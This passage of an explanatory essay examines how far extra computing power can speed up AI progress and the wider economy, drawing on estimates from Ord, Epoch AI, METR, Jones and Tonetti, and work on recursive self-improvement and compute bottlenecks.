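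This growth may be hard to sustain. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading companies have grown faster than that partly by taking a larger share of the chips, which a company can do only until it uses most of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

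Sutton's lesson also holds only when a method has something to search or learn from. AlphaZero, for example, needed the exact rules of chess. More computing power would let a model practise more often in a simulated hospital, but it wouldn't supply the simulation, the patients' files or a reliable grader.

### What computing power buys at each stage

Developers can spend extra computing power on pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, with very different results. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in October 2025, uses published charts to estimate roughly how much extra computing power each would need to produce the same benefit. The last column shows the increase needed to match 100 times as much pretraining, which is about the size of each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

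| Stage | What more computing pays for | What else it needs | Increase for the same benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A larger model and more text | Text worth learning from | 100 times |
| Inference | Longer reasoning and more attempts | A way to recognise a good answer | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | More practice | Tasks with a grader | 1,000,000 times |

Pretraining comes closest to improving every field at once, because the training text covers law, medicine and chemistry together. But Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that growth in pretraining had stalled by late 2024, and that developers then turned to the other two uses of computing power.

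His estimate for reinforcement learning starts from two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. The second gain is about half the first, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for its next model, o3, is roughly consistent with this, since 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from 26% to 88%.

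These returns are logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying the budget by the same factor. On Ord's figures, every tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30 percentage points, and every doubling adds nine. A model that scores 20% at $1 per problem would score 50% at $10 and 80% at $100. With reinforcement learning, a developer that reached 20% for $1 million would need $100 million to reach 50% and $10 billion to reach 80%.

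Logarithmic returns still allow steady progress as long as budgets grow exponentially, and this source of progress ends if the growth stops. If a developer multiplied its reinforcement learning compute by five every year, the score would rise by about 10 points a year. If it multiplied the inference compute spent on each problem by 4.6 every year, the score would rise by about 20 points a year. But the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity has to serve more users and more tasks, so each task gets only part of it.

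Ord thinks scaling up reinforcement learning looked cheap only because developers started with so little of it. In his illustration, training o1 cost 1.01 times as much as pretraining alone, and using ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 raised this to 1.1 times. Once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Much of the benefit also comes from longer reasoning, which customers pay for every time they use the model. Ord concluded that the industry might have lost the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence.

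### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the hardest new tasks often require long and expensive reasoning, but argues that the cost then falls as smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason more briefly, and chips improve. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because its tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year.

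Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by five to ten times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Part of this drop may appear only on benchmarks, because small models that imitate larger ones do especially well on them and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

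The reply also gives reasons to doubt the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to read the slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one, though the study used far less computing power than o1 did.

Progress in 2026 fits the reply better than Ord's gloomier conclusion. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early in the year, estimated that the length of the software tasks models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up more of the budget. No slowdown was visible by April, when METR's estimate reached roughly 17 hours, up from a little over two hours for GPT-5 the previous August. But METR had changed some of the tasks in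 between, and it considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

But Epoch AI's explanation of why reinforcement learning probably improved counts against the idea that more computing power will be enough. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to better and more varied tasks and training environments, and notes that developers had put much of their effort into fields beyond mathematics and programming. If so, more computing power kept improving models partly because people kept building tasks and environments for them to practise on. Falling inference costs help with tasks that a model can already do at some price, but they don't teach it skills it has never learned, such as how to recognise a good appeal to an insurer.

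### Two limits on faster computers

Even if AI became free and instant, it could speed up a process only as far as the rest of the process allowed. Suppose a project takes ten hours, and AI can speed up six of them by a factor of s. The project then takes 4 + 6/s hours, so it runs faster by a factor of

10 / (4 + 6/s) = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/s)

The project runs 1.43 times as fast if s is 2, 2.17 times as fast if s is 10, and 2.46 times as fast if s is 100. As s grows without limit, 0.6/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/0.4, or 2.5. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Barak used the same arithmetic for an economy in which people keep a tenth of the work.

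Amdahl's law treats the remaining steps as fixed, but an organisation with plenty of computing power might find a way to need fewer of them. Economists describe this possibility with a production function:

Y = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r)

Y is output, such as the number of new drugs per year. K is computing power, and L is everything else the work requires, such as researchers, laboratories and patients in trials. The number a is the weight given to computing power. The exponent r, which can't exceed 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other.

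Let a = 0.5, r = −1 and L = 1. Then

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5) = 2K / (K + 1)

At the starting point, K = 1 and Y = 1. As K grows, 0.5/K shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 1/0.5 = 2. Unlimited computing power therefore at most doubles output.

The result reverses if r is zero or positive. With r = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = (0.5√K + 0.5)², which grows without limit. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but Y approaches √K as r approaches zero.

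| Computing power, K | Output if r = −1 | Output if r = 0 | Output if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

When r is negative, both inputs are essential. For example, a bakery with unlimited flour and one oven can bake only what fits in the oven. When r is positive, either input can replace the other, as gas and electricity can both heat a house. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). The inputs mainly complement each other when σ is below 1 and mainly replace each other when it is above 1. An r of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

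### Drug development and mathematics

Computers can't speed up a large part of drug development. Researchers choose a target in the body, design a molecule that affects it and test the molecule on cells and animals. They then run trials in people, usually in three phases that start with safety and end with a comparison in hundreds or thousands of patients. Suppose this takes 12 years: four before the human trials, seven in trials and one with the regulator. If AI finished all the work before the trials instantly, eight years would remain, and the process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

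The length of a clinical trial depends on how long a treatment's effects take to appear in patients. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over three years, researchers have to follow people for three years. In an extreme case, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence, so faster computers could have saved two days at most. US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later.

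Those 11 months were still far shorter than usual. Companies overlapped the phases, governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and the virus was so common that the trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the groups. In the formula, these conditions raised L rather than K. AI could help by recruiting patients faster or preparing documents, but trials with other patients and diseases won't always produce results so soon.

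Computing power could help more by improving the choice of drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI raised this to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, though each would take as long as before. To choose that well, a model would have to predict how a molecule affects the whole human body. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures, but no similar collection shows what thousands of untested molecules do to patients, and building one would require more trials.

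Almost nothing in mathematics has to wait for the world outside the computer. The Riemann proof, for example, required no patients or laboratory equipment. If AI can speed up 99% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 100 times, rather than 2.5. Mathematicians have also adopted AI quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using it, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

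Eventually the remaining 1% would matter even there. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Most professions fall somewhere between mathematics and drug development. A lawyer's research can become much faster, for example, but the lawyer still has to wait for the hearing date the court sets.

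### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have applied this reasoning to the US economy. In their model, as in Kremer's O-ring model, the weakest tasks hold back the total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines did some of the economy's tasks with infinite productivity while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

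(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives both limits above, 2.5 for a share of 60% and 2 for a share of 50%. Jones and Tonetti think σ = 0.3 is more realistic for the economy, and that value gives smaller gains.

Software makes up about 2% of US output. Infinite productivity in software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which AI does all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they assume accounts for a third of the economy. Output would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if σ is 0.5, and it would more than triple if σ is 0.75. These figures leave out the further rise in output if the displaced office workers moved to the remaining tasks.

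The same model also explains why past automation mattered so much. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so performance on a task starts to improve faster once machines take it over. If American businesses had stopped handing over tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed, even though the machines they already used would have kept improving. Similarly, an AI model that becomes a hundred times better at mathematics may do less for a company than one that becomes barely adequate at the company's last few manual steps.

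Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the trend of past automation, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. (No real economy can have infinite income. The result means that growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer applies.)

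The historical estimates depend on which tasks machines took over and when. The two economists got this information by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation actually proceeded at half the measured speed, the estimated minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The more important dispute is about the future. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, accepts Jones's view that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly while the effect on economic growth stays modest for a decade or two. Bayesian Investor (2026), a personal blog, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it thinks automation will happen much earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. We can't settle this from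 history, because no earlier technology had the potential to do every task. But if general models do remove the bottlenecks one by one, growth will accelerate mainly when the last ones are removed.

### Could AI automate its own improvement?

If AI could do AI research, it might improve quickly enough to benefit every field at once. Better models would find better training methods, which would produce still better models, even with the same number of chips. Developers might then no longer need to work on each field separately.

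Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong this loop has to be to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measure ability with Epoch AI's general index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Suppose researchers find training methods that make computing power go 1% further:

- The improvement raises the next model's score by about 0.065 points.
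- If each point makes AI research 15% more productive, research productivity rises by 0.065 × 15%, or about 1%.
- On past trends, 1% more research effort eventually makes computing power go about another 1% further.

If a point is worth exactly 15%, each round of the loop reproduces the original improvement. If it is worth more, each improvement is larger than the last and progress accelerates by itself. If it is worth less, the improvements shrink and progress stalls.

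Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raised productivity by at most about 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research about nine times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

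The loop has probably become stronger since. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and Epoch AI found in October that its researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. In November, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Globaia summarises METR's estimate as a rough doubling of the pace of progress, though METR added that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. A doubled pace is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, especially while Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year.

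### Can research labour replace experiments?

AI researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they train a model with it, so research requires computing power for experiments as well as people with ideas. Estimates from Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggest that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

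They might also need fewer experiments if they thought harder about which ones to run or tested ideas on small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could run 1,000 small tests for the price of one full-size test. Sceptics reply that some ideas work only at full size, so researchers eventually have to run full-size tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over this period computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' salaries. If the two can replace each other easily, companies should have responded by buying far more computing per researcher, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the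 relative price of computing went with about 2.6% more of it per researcher. By this estimate, abundant AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

But leading models also grew enormously over the same years, so a realistic experiment required much more computing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of near-full-size experiments a company could afford. Each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

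In that case, a rapid software-only explosion would require each discovery to make the next much easier to find. Progress would then have exploded even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data can't show which version is right. The study has only 27 observations, and its staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training each year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

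Current experience can't settle the question either, because the competing theories predict similar speedups while AI's help is modest. A researcher at METR (2026) guesses that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. At that productivity, the production function above, with equal weights, gives a pace 1.6 times as fast for r = −1, 1.9 times for r = 0 and 2.1 times for r = 0.5. Uncertainty about how much AI helps is larger than these differences. If AI made researchers 100 times as productive, research would be 2, 10 or 30 times as fast, respectively.

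A proper experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

A shortage of chips for training could also stop the loop. There is evidence that some improved methods help much more at large scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which ability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the methods (A). If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. More capable AI would bring in money to buy them, but chips and data centres take time to build, and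 at least 20 data centre projects in the United States were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better technology can help research. It can produce more AI research from the same chips, or it can shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. If the tasks complement each other, those left to people soon limit the gains from the first kind of improvement, and the second kind removes that limit. Buying more chips resembles the first kind because it adds copies of the same AI system, with the same weaknesses.

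### Faster AI research might still leave some fields behind

AI could become excellent at AI research without improving much at other jobs, because a program can score a new training algorithm, just as it can measure the speed of software. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities of this kind "narrow", in contrast to the "broad" abilities that most economic work requires. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to speed up its own development. Mathematics, programming and computational chemistry might then improve quickly while messier fields progressed slowly, which would widen the gap between fields.

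The loop could also stall within AI research. If two steps of training each use half the computing and AI finds ways to make only one of them more efficient, total efficiency can at most double. Some methods are also close to their limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip.

Narrow progress could spread to other fields. Automated researchers could build training environments for other professions, which would reduce one of the main costs of entering a new field. They might also discover how to make a model learn from a few examples and update its weights while it works, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues themselves raise. Such a model could join a law firm, receive comments on its first ten contracts and write the eleventh the way the firm wants it. This would reduce the work of preparing models for each field far more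 than running today's methods on more chips would. But a new drug would still need a trial, and a hospital would still have to find out whether the model was safe for its own patients.
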